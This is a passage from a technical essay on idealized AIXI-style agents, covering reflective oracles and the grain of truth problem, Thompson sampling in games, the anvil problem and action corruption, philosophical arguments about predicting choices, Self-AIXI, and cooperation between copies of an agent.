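The players above know each other's programs, but in most games players have to learn how their opponents behave. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever and see all previous moves. Each player knows his own payoffs, has a prior over the others' strategies, and always acts optimally given his beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every prior contains a grain of truth, the players learn to predict one another, and their play eventually looks like that of an *ε-Nash equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing his strategy alone.

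The theorem doesn't show where such priors come from. Each player's actual strategy is a best response to his own beliefs, so his opponents must give positive probability to that best response. This requires a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Finding a large class with this property is the *grain of truth problem*.

Small examples are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One example is the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. If a player expects his opponent to start defecting at step 10, his best response is to start at step 9, and this strategy is also in the class. Leike and colleagues show that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates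 first and then copies the opponent's last move, destroys the property. Against an opponent who may be playing tit-for-tat, a player can do better by going back to cooperating after a defection, which none of the original strategies does.

A prior cannot give positive weight to every strategy, because there are uncountably many. The computable strategies are countable, but a best response to a belief about all of them may not be computable. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years to find the first non-trivial class that avoids both problems.

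That class consists of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. The construction with the program $Q$ gives a mixture $\zeta$ that belongs to the class and dominates every strategy in it. Each player uses $\zeta$ to forecast every opponent. A program with the oracle can compute the best response to this forecast, so the best response is also in the class. $\zeta$ therefore dominates it, and each player's forecast contains a grain of truth.

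Wyeth and colleagues combine this with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In any computable repeated game that the players know, Bayesian players of this kind almost surely reach a point after which their play stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up choosing heads about half the time. Leike and colleagues claimed such a result in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, note that it neither proved the result nor constructed the class of strategies. The earlier paper also required players to know that their opponents are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary.

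The theorem describes how the players eventually behave, and they may behave very differently before then. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a player has seen his opponent choose rock most of the time. He would naturally choose paper, even though the equilibrium strategy is to choose all three equally often.

### Two impossibility results

Two earlier theorems seemed to rule out a solution. John Nachbar's, from 1997, applies to repeated games such as Matching Pennies. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues give, no class of strategies can meet all four of these conditions:

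1. Each player learns to predict the other.
2. Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, never lead out of the class.
3. For every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one in the class whose every move the random strategy would make with probability above some fixed ε.
4. Each player always has a strategy in the class that is within ε of a best response.

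The conditions conflict in Matching Pennies. Suppose the first player's strategy $\pi$ is within ε of a best response, and let $\pi'$ be the deterministic strategy that the third condition provides for it. By the second condition, the second player may be using a strategy that always does the opposite of $\pi'$. Once the first player has learned to predict this opponent, he could win every round. But in each round $\pi$ still makes the same move as $\pi'$, which loses, with probability above ε, so $\pi$ falls short of the best response by more than ε.

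The reflective class meets every condition except the third. The proof uses an inverting strategy that, at step $t$, asks the oracle about the $t$-th program on the list and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on this list. If one is number 500, the oracle's answer about it at step 500 is certain, so the inverting strategy is certain to make the other move. Therefore, no deterministic strategy in the class can do what the third condition requires for the inverting strategy.

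Dean Foster and Peyton Young's 2001 theorem concerns games whose payoffs are not known exactly in advance. They add a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomizes only if both actions are worth exactly the same to him, and with random payoffs the probability of an exact tie is zero, so the players don't randomize. But if two deterministic players learned to predict each other, each would want to exploit the other. They therefore can't both be rational and learn to predict each other.

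Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it can't include games with arbitrary real-number payoffs. They also reply that ties don't arise by chance when payoffs are computable. The mixture includes programs that sometimes run forever, and the oracle determines how they are completed. This gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the values of two actions exactly equal.

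The first reply narrows the result, because Foster and Young's theorem still holds for payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution, almost all of which no program can compute. The second reply shows how much the players rely on the shared oracle, which supplies the random choices and also adjusts the players' beliefs until they are indifferent between their actions.

### When the players do not know the game

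The result for Bayesian players fails if they also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues show this with two players who are playing Matching Pennies but don't know the game or that they have an opponent. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, and the second wins the rest. Each could win every round by adapting to the other's pattern.

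Neither player departs from his current pattern, because both have dogmatic priors. Each thinks it very likely that any departure would bring a reward of 0 forever. Both also give positive probability to the true environment, so a grain of truth isn't enough to prevent this. A player who knows the rules of Matching Pennies can't hold such a belief, since he can win half of the rounds on average by flipping a coin, whatever his opponent does.

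The remedy is *Thompson sampling*, which makes the agent explore. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a period, and then draws again. The length of each period depends on how quickly future rewards lose value. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous one, a period that covers half of the remaining value lasts 7 steps, and one that covers 99 per cent lasts 44. The share of the remaining value that a period covers must tend to 100 per cent over time.

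Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.001 to the hypothesis that tails would win every round. A Bayesian agent with a dogmatic prior never acts on this hypothesis, so it never learns whether it is true. A Thompson sampler draws the hypothesis about once in a thousand periods and then follows it long enough to see the results.

Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over the reflective class of environments, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any computable game. That is, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The game doesn't have to be repeated, and the players don't have to know that the others exist, because the others are part of each player's environment. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are the players' strategies.

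The prior weights must sum to 1, and a program with the oracle must be able to calculate them. Wyeth and colleagues point out that with the usual weights $2^{-K}$, drawing a hypothesis may fail, leaving the agent without instructions. They could not find a way for the oracle to fill in the missing weight, because the completed weights might not sum to 1.

The players also learn little about situations that never arise. They converge to best responses on the course that the game takes, but they may respond badly to moves that nobody makes. Players who know each other's strategies from the start, as in the earlier result, don't have this weakness.

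Exploration can also be harmful, because in some environments a wrong action really does lead to a reward of 0 forever. A Thompson sampler will try such an action if the hypothesis it draws recommends it. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the agent's expected reward with the best it could still achieve. After the mistake, both are 0.

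## AIXI predicting its own actions from the physics of its brain

Even with a reflective oracle, AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as inputs, so none of them makes those actions depend on the state of a computer. Critics conclude that AIXI, if it had a robot body, might eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, which is called the *anvil problem*. The agent may learn what an anvil does to silicon and notice that the contents of certain memory chips match its own forecasts. But in every world it considers, its actions continue after those chips are destroyed.

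Hutter, in conversations with Wyeth, has always denied that AIXI would predict its own actions from the physics of its brain. He argues that humans long believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. Wyeth was not convinced, because humans can also discover that their thinking is physical, for example by seeing a person's behaviour change when a surgeon puts electrodes into their brain. The two disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could learn the same thing from that experiment. They eventually traced the disagreement to their different ideas of what AIXI should do after its body has done something it did not choose.

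### Two ways to treat an unchosen action

Maximizing expected reward from the start determines what AIXI does only in histories that its own choices can produce. Histories with other actions are *off-policy*. The formula in the first section covers them in the most obvious way, by taking the recorded actions as given and choosing the best next one. Call this agent *plain AIXI*. It behaves like someone who takes over the controller after watching a clumsy friend play a video game, and who doesn't treat the friend's choice of bad moves as evidence about the rules.

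The alternative, which Wyeth devised with Hutter and now calls *hardened AIXI*, ignores the recorded actions. It remembers only its percepts, and from these it recalculates at every step what it would have chosen so far:

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is AIXI's policy with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Hardened AIXI then carries on as if it had taken the actions $a^*_1,a^*_2,\dots$ all along.

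The two agents behave identically as long as nothing interferes with their actions. Suppose pressing button 1 gives a reward of 1 and pressing button 0 gives none, but someone has crossed the robot's wires, so its arm always presses the button the agent did not choose. Plain AIXI's record contains the buttons the arm pressed. This record fits the true rule that button 1 gives the reward, so the agent keeps choosing 1, the arm keeps pressing 0, and the agent gets no reward. Hardened AIXI reconstructs a history of the buttons it chose, in which choosing 0 gives the reward and choosing 1 does not. Once it has tried both, it chooses 0 and gets the reward every time.

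Recalculating the past makes approximating step $t$ about $t$ times slower. The $\varepsilon$-optimal version is still limit-computable, because the guesses for step 1 eventually settle, then those for step 2, and so on.

Wyeth suspects that humans are more like hardened AIXI. We remember seeing and feeling our arm go up, but those memories are percepts. Perhaps we keep no separate record of choosing to raise it and reconstruct the choice afterwards. He admits this argument is far from rigorous.

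### Moving the interference into the environment

*Action corruption* is interference that makes an agent's body carry out a different action from the one the agent computed. Let $a_t$ be the computed action and $b_t$ the action carried out. The probability of $b_t$ is $f(b_t\mid b_{<t}\,e_{<t}\,a_t)$, which depends on the computed action and on all earlier carried-out actions $b_{<t}$ and percepts $e_{<t}$.

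For any environment $\mu$, one can define another environment $\mu_f$ that contains the corruption. It takes the computed actions as inputs, corrupts them according to $f$, and passes the results on to $\mu$:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{b_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,b_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(b_i\mid b_{<i}\,e_{<i}\,a_i).$$

The robot in the earlier example cleans up a nuclear site. It receives a reward of 0.5 for staying outside a certain room, 1 for entering and moving carefully, and 0 for entering and moving carelessly. Radiation in the room makes it move carelessly on 80 per cent of its visits, whatever it chose. Careful movement always earns a reward of 1 in $\mu$, but choosing careful movement earns that reward only 20 per cent of the time in $\mu_f$.

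The theorem is that hardened AIXI, acting in $\mu$ under the corruption $f$, receives every percept sequence with the same probability as plain AIXI acting in $\mu_f$ without corruption. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two agents also have the same expected reward.

Hardened AIXI ignores the actions its body carried out, so its choice at step $i$ is $a^*_i$ in every term of the sum above. The probability that it sees $e_{1:t}$ is therefore the right-hand side of the definition with $a^*$ in place of $a$, which equals $\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*_{1:t})$. In $\mu_f$, plain AIXI chooses these same actions when it sees these percepts. The proof would fail for plain AIXI under corruption, because its choices depend on the earlier $b_i$ and so differ between terms of the sum.

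In the example, plain AIXI keeps going into the room, expecting a reward of 1 and getting 0.2 on average. Hardened AIXI is in the same position as an agent in a world where careful choices in that room usually fail. If hardened AIXI kept entering, its estimate of the reward would fall towards 0.2, and it would prefer to stay outside.

Wyeth interprets the theorem as showing that hardened AIXI deals optimally with computable corruption. "Optimally" here can only mean as well as AIXI does in $\mu_f$. The proof works for any deterministic policy, including one that always presses the same button, so it guarantees only equal rewards, which may be low. If $f$ is computable, $\mu_f$ is in AIXI's hypothesis class, and the usual guarantees apply with their usual limitations. For example, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior may do badly in $\mu_f$, and its hardened version will then do equally badly under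 corruption.

### Did the choice move the arm, or did physics?

Suppose the percepts include an image of everything the body does, as if the robot stood in front of a mirror. Plain AIXI learns nothing about its brain from this image, because the image always matches the recorded action, even if a surgeon caused the movement. Hardened AIXI can compare the image with the choice it computed.

Two hypotheses could explain why a robot's arm moves left or right. Under the *choice hypothesis*, the arm moves in the direction the agent chose. Under the *physics hypothesis*, the circuits in the robot's head determine the direction, and the agent's input has no effect. The choice hypothesis receives the agent's choice as an input, so it can predict the movement with certainty. The physics hypothesis has to predict the movement from the circuits, but no hypothesis in AIXI's class contains a complete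 model of a computer that runs AIXI.

Suppose the physics hypothesis gives each actual movement a probability of only 0.9. It then loses $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or about 0.152 bits, per movement. Over 100 undisturbed actions it loses 15.2 bits and the choice hypothesis loses none, so the odds shift toward the choice hypothesis by a factor of nearly 38,000. The choice hypothesis may start with a lower weight because it needs an exception to the laws of physics where the wires reach the motors. If describing this exception takes 100 extra bits, the choice hypothesis catches up after about 660 actions.

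This argument requires the physics hypothesis to keep losing bits, and nobody has proved that it does. AIXI's policy is incomputable, meaning that no program gives the right choice for every possible history, but the agent lives through only one history. If it chooses "left" every time, a hypothesis under which the circuits always send "left" loses only a finite number of bits, and the choice hypothesis may never catch up. Continuing losses are more plausible in a complicated world, where AIXI keeps meeting new problems.

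The physics hypothesis cannot affect AIXI's decisions, even if it gets most of the weight. Under that hypothesis the arm moves the same way whatever the agent chooses, so every choice has the same expected reward. Suppose the physics hypothesis has weight 0.99 and predicts a reward of 0.3 for either choice, while the choice hypothesis has weight 0.01 and predicts 1 for left and 0 for right. Left is then worth 0.307 and right 0.297. AIXI chooses left, just as it would if it were sure it had control, although it is almost certain that it is a passive observer. Nor can the physics hypothesis lead AIXI to avoid the anvil, since under that hypothesis no choice would keep the anvil away.

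Brain surgery provides more useful evidence. Suppose engineers switch on an electrode in the robot's head during 20 further movements, and the arm goes against the agent's choice in 10 of them. A single mismatch would refute a choice hypothesis that allowed no exceptions, so we assume the choice hypothesis assigns probability 0.99 to the arm matching the choice in each movement. We also assume the physics hypothesis assigns probability 0.99 to each movement that occurs while the current is on, because the current's effect on the arm is simple. A third hypothesis predicts movements from the agent's choice when the current is off and from physics when it is on.

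| Hypothesis | Bits lost over 100 undisturbed actions | Bits lost over 20 actions with the electrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm always follows the choice | 1.4 | 66.6 | 68.0 |
| Physics always moves the arm | 15.2 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| The arm follows the choice except when the current is on | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

With the electrode on, the comparison between choice and physics reverses. The hypothesis with the exception, which has the form $\mu_f$, does well in both conditions. Wyeth expects AIXI to adopt such a hypothesis and therefore believe that it has free will exactly when it does. This is an intuition about how a very flexible hypothesis class behaves, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

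### From an electrode to an anvil

An AIXI that has learned about the electrode has still never seen an anvil land on its head. Wyeth argues in three steps that it would avoid the anvil, and some steps are better supported than others.

1. Before engineers give the robot powerful arms, they tamper with its brain without damaging it, and it learns to predict the results. The theorem supports this step. If the corruption is computable, $\mu_f$ is in the class, and AIXI's forecasts of what follows from its own policy converge to the truth.
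2. The agent infers that an anvil would corrupt its actions permanently. The corruption it has seen follows physical laws that it already knows, so a hypothesis that extends those laws to a crushed brain needs few extra bits. This is an appeal to Ockham's razor. No convergence theorem covers it, because the agent has never dropped the anvil, and a badly chosen universal machine could favour a different extension.
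3. The agent prefers to avoid permanent corruption. That depends on the rewards. AIXI counts the end of its percepts as a reward of 0 forever, which is the worst outcome if rewards are never negative. If it expects a reward of −1 at every future step, 0 is an improvement.

Even if all three steps succeed, AIXI doesn't come to believe that its choices depend on its brain. In $\mu_f$, crushing the brain leaves the agent's ability to choose intact but stops its choices from having any effect. This may be enough to make the agent avoid the anvil, but it leaves out some kinds of damage, because the rule $f$ changes only the action that leaves the agent. If radiation changes the percepts in the robot's memory, its reconstruction of its past choices will be wrong, and the theorem does not apply.

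Wyeth also concedes that hardened AIXI can learn about its place in the world only from such interference, and perhaps not from merely seeing computers. He is not sure whether this would ever matter in practice.

### Pain and upgrades

Readers of Wyeth's argument objected to Hutter's comparison with humans because people felt pain when they damaged their bodies, whatever they believed about souls. One reader added that people who cannot feel pain do the equivalent of dropping an anvil on their heads, such as poking themselves in the eye to see how others react, jumping off roofs to impress friends, or walking on an injured foot until it needs amputation.

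Wyeth answered that engineers could give AIXI pain by lowering its reward whenever sensors detect a risk to its body. Nobody would have to tell AIXI which objects belong to its body. It would receive these pain signals long before it understood them, and would learn to avoid what causes them.

This would work for a dualistic agent, because pain is another percept that follows from certain actions. But it weakens Hutter's argument, because the human record then shows only that dualists who feel pain can manage, not that dualistic reasoning is safe by itself. Pain also teaches an agent only about harm that its sensors detect and that it survives. A robot gets no warning of radiation in its memory chips unless someone foresaw the problem and installed a detector. Wyeth thinks that a sufficiently intelligent agent could learn from tampering to protect itself even without such sensors, though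 he expects it to need a few other tricks.

Another reader raised the opposite case, in which the agent gains computing power. An approximation of AIXI can learn what happens when it loses computing power, because it can model something weaker than itself. But it can't work out what it would do if it were ten times smarter, let alone after several such upgrades. Wyeth agreed that increases may be harder to understand than decreases, and considers it an open question whether hardened AIXI would seek more computing power.

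The robot's method of reconstructing its past might give it a reason to want more computing power. Suppose it turned left after a short calculation. Later, with a faster computer, it recalculates that choice and gets "turn right". The mismatch looks like corruption, so the robot might conclude that more computing power makes its body carry out its choices more reliably. Wyeth has not been able to prove this, because the approximations may be unstable. He has since given up hope that AIXI's theory can deal directly with limited computing power. An agent that can compute as much as AIXI has no use for a calculator or scratch paper, so the theory offers little guidance on when to use them.

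### What a reflective oracle would change

With a reflective oracle, the physics hypothesis can include a complete model of the robot's circuits and use the oracle to calculate what they will do. Whenever one action is strictly better than the others, the physics hypothesis predicts the movement with certainty, and the loss of 15.2 bits disappears. The choice and physics hypotheses then fit an undisturbed history equally well. They differ only in what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, so their prior weights determine which is more probable. The physics hypothesis still has no effect on decisions, because under it the arm ignores the agent's input.

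The oracle creates a new problem for hardened AIXI, which is defined only for deterministic policies. When two actions are equally good, a reflective agent chooses between them using a random answer from the oracle. If it later recalculates the choice, it calls the oracle again and may get a different answer. In Matching Pennies, if both actions are equally good in every round, the recalculated action would differ from the original half the time, and the agent would mistake the difference for corruption. It could store the oracle's answers instead, but it would then have to trust a record that interference can change.

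### People and machines that defy predictions

The physics hypothesis predicts a movement before it happens. Since at least 1950, when Karl Popper discussed the limits of predicting machines, philosophers have argued about what happens if an agent learns of such a prediction in time to do something else.

Donald MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, imagines someone choosing between porridge and prunes. If the brain is deterministic, an observer who knows its state and everything that can affect it could secretly forecast the choice. But if the observer shows the chooser the forecast, reading it changes the brain state on which it was based. MacKay argues that allowing for this change leads to an endless regress, because the observer must also allow for the effects of allowing for it. MacKay takes the chooser's ability to defy a forecast as the mark of a voluntary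 act, unlike a sneeze, which happens whether or not anyone has announced it.

The regress isn't always endless. The observer can work out what the chooser would do after reading "porridge" and what he would do after reading "prunes". This gives four possible cases.

| Choice after reading "porridge" | Choice after reading "prunes" | Forecast that comes true when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Porridge | Porridge | "Porridge" |
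| Prunes | Prunes | "Prunes" |
| Porridge | Prunes | Either |
| Prunes | Porridge | Neither |

Only someone who always does the opposite of what he is told he will do makes a correct announcement impossible. A man who eats porridge every morning, whatever anyone tells him, does so voluntarily, and the observer can correctly tell him in advance that he will eat it. MacKay objects that any forecast loses its scientific validity when the chooser sees it, because it becomes an invitation to choose. That fairly describes a person who does whatever he reads, but the forecast about the porridge eater is still correct.

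In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) considers people who want to do the opposite of what an observer predicts, and argues that even a secret forecast can fail against them. Suppose porridge is worth 5 to the chooser, prunes are worth 3, and surprising the observer is worth another 3. If he thinks the observer expects porridge, prunes are worth 6 to him and porridge 5, so he takes prunes. Scriven calls such a person *contrapredictive*.

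Suppose this person also knows all the observer's information and has time to work out what follows from it. If the information implied that he would choose porridge, he would deduce this and take prunes, and the same argument rules out predicting prunes. True information can't imply a false prediction, so it implies no prediction. Scriven concludes that determinism, if true, makes it possible to explain every choice afterwards but not to predict every choice beforehand. He compares this with Gödel's theorem. New knowledge about a person makes new predictions possible, but once that person has the same knowledge, some of his choices again can't be predicted from it.

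In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that this argument tacitly assumes both people can finish their calculations. The chooser has to repeat the observer's calculation, which has to take account of the chooser's. Suppose each needs at least one step more than the other has, so that they can't both finish. If the chooser has 1,000 steps, an observer with 1,001 finishes and predicts him correctly. If the chooser then gets 1,002 steps, he avoids being predicted.

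So every chooser may be predictable by some observer, even if for every observer there is some chooser who can escape prediction. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't help Scriven, because the observer could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever stop unless the hidden premise is true after all.

A reflective oracle makes this premise true. The observer wants his forecast and the choice to match, and the chooser wants them to differ, so they are playing Matching Pennies. Each finishes after one query, and the observer is right half the time. Scriven's chooser therefore cannot be predicted with certainty, but only because the oracle answers at random. Scriven wanted a stronger result, because he knew that anyone can become hard to predict by using a randomizing device.

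Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, avoids the dispute about calculation by making the predictor announce its prediction. Her *counterpredictive device* is a physical version of the inverting world, a box that flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given the prediction "red". It is easy to build and completely deterministic. As with the inverting world, more computing power doesn't help the predictor.

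### Why determinism does not provide the prediction

The box seems to conflict with an idea of Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 he described an intelligence that knows the position and motion of everything in a deterministic universe and can therefore calculate the whole future. If this intelligence were part of the universe, it should be able to predict what the box will do.

Ismael argues that no part of the universe could have this knowledge. Nothing travels faster than light, but anything within a light-hour of the box could affect what it does an hour from now. Information about the most distant of these influences arrives only as the box acts, so the predictor never has all the facts that determine the result early enough to give the box a forecast. In Newton's physics, which has no such speed limit, no list of local facts is enough, because something not on the list could always interfere.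 In the abstract for her talk *Laplace Meets Gödel*, Ismael (2024) goes further and denies that any physical theory allows an intelligence inside the world to predict everything.

This explains why a part of the world can't be certain about the whole future, but it doesn't fully explain the box. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* considers a similar explanation, which blames the limited precision of measurements, and points out that a box can be robust against small errors, for example by flashing green for a whole range of lever positions. The predictor then knows enough to forecast the light, but the forecast is still wrong if the predictor feeds it to the box. Distant influences are also a weak explanation if the box is in a quiet laboratory and will flash in one second.

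A world that consists of a computer program receives no outside input, and a predictor in it doesn't need to measure anything. By Kleene's theorem, the predictor can have the full text of that world, including its laws, its initial state, the device and the predictor itself. The predictor still can't announce a correct forecast, because the device makes either forecast false.

Dorst reports that the philosophers Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joaquin think the logical impossibility of a correct announcement is a sufficient explanation. Dorst wants to know what prevents the predictor from having the knowledge it would need. He argues that laws of nature summarize everything that ever happens, so they depend partly on what the device will do, and a predictor cannot know them in advance. The program world is evidence that this answer isn't needed, because the predictor there has the correct laws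 in its own text and they don't help.

Ismael's paper also gives an explanation that does apply to the program world. The forecast is one of the causes of the event it predicts, so the predictor would have to know its own forecast before making it. She calls a forecast's effect on the event it predicts *interference*. Interference is negligible for predictions of the tides and large for predictions of elections and stock prices.

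Determinism therefore implies only that an agent's act follows from the laws of physics and the complete state of the world, not that the agent could use a prediction of it. An outside observer may be able to calculate the act. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, accepts this for human decisions but argues that the person deciding cannot know the result beforehand, because if he knew it, he would already have decided.

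Determinism doesn't forbid such a use either. The man who always eats porridge can learn of the forecast and buy milk the night before. The forecast helps him make other plans, but not choose his breakfast. If someone eats whatever the forecast names, either of the two possible forecasts would be correct, so the observer determines what he eats by announcing one. If someone does the opposite of what the forecast says, no forecast he hears can be correct.

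None of this settles whether people are free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes the fear of determinism as a fear of being like marionettes, which are controlled by their strings whether or not anyone can predict their movements.

Ismael thinks interference can be an advantage. If a machine is asked what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct, so it can choose the answer whose effects it prefers. She thinks deciding is similar, because whatever a person decides, it is true that he decides it. Once his decision is known, its earlier causes don't help predict his movement, as long as they affect the movement only through the decision. The choice hypothesis has the same advantage over the physics hypothesis. When the agent's choice is known, a circuit model that is right nine times in ten is redundant, until an engineer switches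 on the electrode and the arm stops following the choice.

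## Agents that forecast their own choices

AIXI works out its best action without forecasting what it will do, and when it plans ahead it assumes that it will carry out the rest of the plan. People often plan around what they expect themselves to do. For example, someone who knows that he sleeps through the first alarm sets a second one. An agent can do this only if it predicts its own actions. Its forecasts of its later behaviour then influence what it chooses now, and they may be wrong about situations it has never been in.

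### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI, which keeps two mixtures. The first, $\xi$, forecasts percepts from actions, as in AIXI. The second, $\zeta$, mixes over policies to forecast the agent's own next action. The agent updates the weights in $\xi$ using percepts and the weights in $\zeta$ using actions.

Self-AIXI optimizes only its next action. For each available action $a$, it calculates the expected discounted reward $Q(h,a)$ of taking $a$ after the history $h$ and then behaving as $\zeta$ forecasts. It takes the action with the highest value. AIXI also optimizes every later action, and must repeat this after each percept.

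One step of planning can be enough because the improvements accumulate. The best action is worth at least as much as the average over the actions that $\zeta$ forecasts, so the agent does at least as well as its own forecast. When it does better, $\zeta$ learns from this behaviour and forecasts a better agent, and the next choice can improve on that forecast. MuZero, a game-playing program, uses the same idea when it trains a network to predict the moves its search selects. Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two.

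The main theorem about Self-AIXI is that its expected reward converges to the reward AIXI could expect after the same history. The theorem assumes that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy and that the agent's forecasts about actions it does not take are not too pessimistic.

### Putting the agent's policy in its own class

Catt and colleagues suggest meeting the first assumption by adding the missing policy to the class, as one can do with a mixture $\xi$ over environments. If $\xi$ is not in its own class, one can add it with some weight and scale down the other weights. The new mixture is a weighted average of $\xi$ with itself, so it still equals $\xi$.

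The trick doesn't work for policies. Adding Self-AIXI's policy to the class changes $\zeta$, because the policy and $\zeta$ make different forecasts. The new $\zeta$ changes the values $Q(h,a)$, which may change the agent's choices. If they change, the added policy is no longer the agent's policy. Catt and colleagues left the choice of a suitable class to future work.

Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to supply a policy class that contains Self-AIXI's own policy. They take the class that solved the grain of truth problem, which contains every policy that a program with the oracle can carry out, and use its dominating mixture as $\zeta$. Self-AIXI's policy belongs to this class because such a program can carry it out using the one-query method of comparing actions. The policy and $\zeta$ still depend on each other, but a reflective oracle's answers about them must already be consistent.

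The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then implies that $\zeta$'s forecasts of the agent's actions converge to the true probabilities. It does not guarantee this for forecasts of what the agent would do after an action it never takes.

### One belief about the agent and its world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about its environment. Wyeth proposes an agent without this separation, *self-reflective AIXI*. It has a single mixture $\rho$ over programs with a reflective oracle, each of which generates the whole history of actions and percepts. Joint AIXI, discussed earlier, has beliefs of the same form without the oracle, but it plans as if it controlled all its later actions. Self-reflective AIXI plans one step ahead:

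$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots\;\big|\;h,a\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which each reward counts less than the one before.

Forecasting its own choices helps the robot at the nuclear site. After enough visits to the irradiated room, self-reflective AIXI predicts that it will probably move carelessly there, so it values entering at 0.2, less than the 0.5 it earns outside, and stays out. Unlike hardened AIXI, it doesn't have to recalculate its past choices.

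In the problem of the robot with crossed wires, this agent does worse than hardened AIXI because it keeps selecting the button it wants pressed and earns nothing. Wyeth finds this fairly reasonable, because a decision theory should specify which action an agent wants if it has control.

Wyeth also shows that merging the two beliefs changes less than one might expect. Write $\zeta\xi(h)$ for the probability that Self-AIXI's two mixtures together give to a history $h$. The argument has two parts:

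1. A program with the oracle can draw actions from $\zeta$ and percepts from $\xi$. This program is one of the hypotheses in $\rho$, with some weight $c$, so $\rho(h)\geq c\,\zeta\xi(h)$.
2. The forecasts that $\rho$ makes for percepts define an environment, and a program with the oracle can calculate them. This environment is therefore in $\xi$'s class, with some weight $w$. In the same way, $\rho$'s forecasts for actions define a policy in $\zeta$'s class, with some weight $v$. Multiplying the two inequalities gives $\zeta\xi(h)\geq wv\,\rho(h)$.

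If $c$ is $2^{-40}$, and $w$ and $v$ are each $2^{-20}$, neither belief assigns a history more than $2^{40}$ times the probability that the other assigns it, so their total logarithmic losses differ by at most 40 bits, however long the history. The second part fails without an oracle, because $\rho$'s forecasts would then be harder to compute than its hypotheses.

Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and that self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. He considers this only a difference in inductive bias, meaning what the agent expects before it has much evidence. But a difference of 40 bits can reverse an individual forecast. After some history, one agent's beliefs could put the probability of a reward at 0.999 and the other's at 0.001. If they disagree this way about what follows an action that neither takes, they never see evidence that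 would correct the disagreement. The two agents can therefore agree closely about what will happen and still make different choices.

### Choices as evidence about other agents

Meulemans and colleagues think the joint form matters most when an agent meets others like itself. They call a complete description of an agent and its environment a *universe*, and an agent that holds a weighted mixture of universes an *embedded Bayesian agent*. The agent updates the weights on its own actions as well as its percepts, so its own choice can be evidence about what another agent will do.

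They measure this link by comparing the weight of a universe with the product of the separate weights of its two parts, a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$:

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector, and is sure that its opponent is of the same type. It then gives the universe with two cooperators a weight of 1/2. If it treated the two types as independent, the weight would be 1/4, so $S$ is 1 bit. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always contains links of this kind, whichever universal machine defines it. Intuitively, a program for two identical agents needs to describe the agent only once.

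The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The players care only about the current round, and neither knows at first that the other is a copy. Each assigns prior probability $\alpha$ to facing a copy and $1-\alpha$ to facing an unrelated opponent.

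Let $p$ be the agent's current probability that the opponent is a copy. The probability that the opponent cooperates is exactly $p$ higher if the agent cooperates than if it defects. Cooperation has the higher expected utility when this difference is above 1/2, so the agent cooperates when it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

If the prior probability $\alpha$ that the players are copies is 0.1, both start by defecting. Each round in which they make the same choice is evidence that they are copies. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects in the first $k$ rounds against a defector. Copies both defect for $k$ rounds with probability $m_k$, and unrelated players do so with probability $m_k^2$. The players therefore switch to cooperation once $0.1\,m_k$ exceeds $0.9\,m_k^2$, which happens when $m_k$ falls below 1/9. Suppose 5 per cent of policies always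 defect, and in each round half of the other policies that have only defected so far cooperate. After four rounds $m_k$ is about 0.109, so both players cooperate from the fifth round on. If more than a ninth of all policies always defected, the players would never begin to cooperate.

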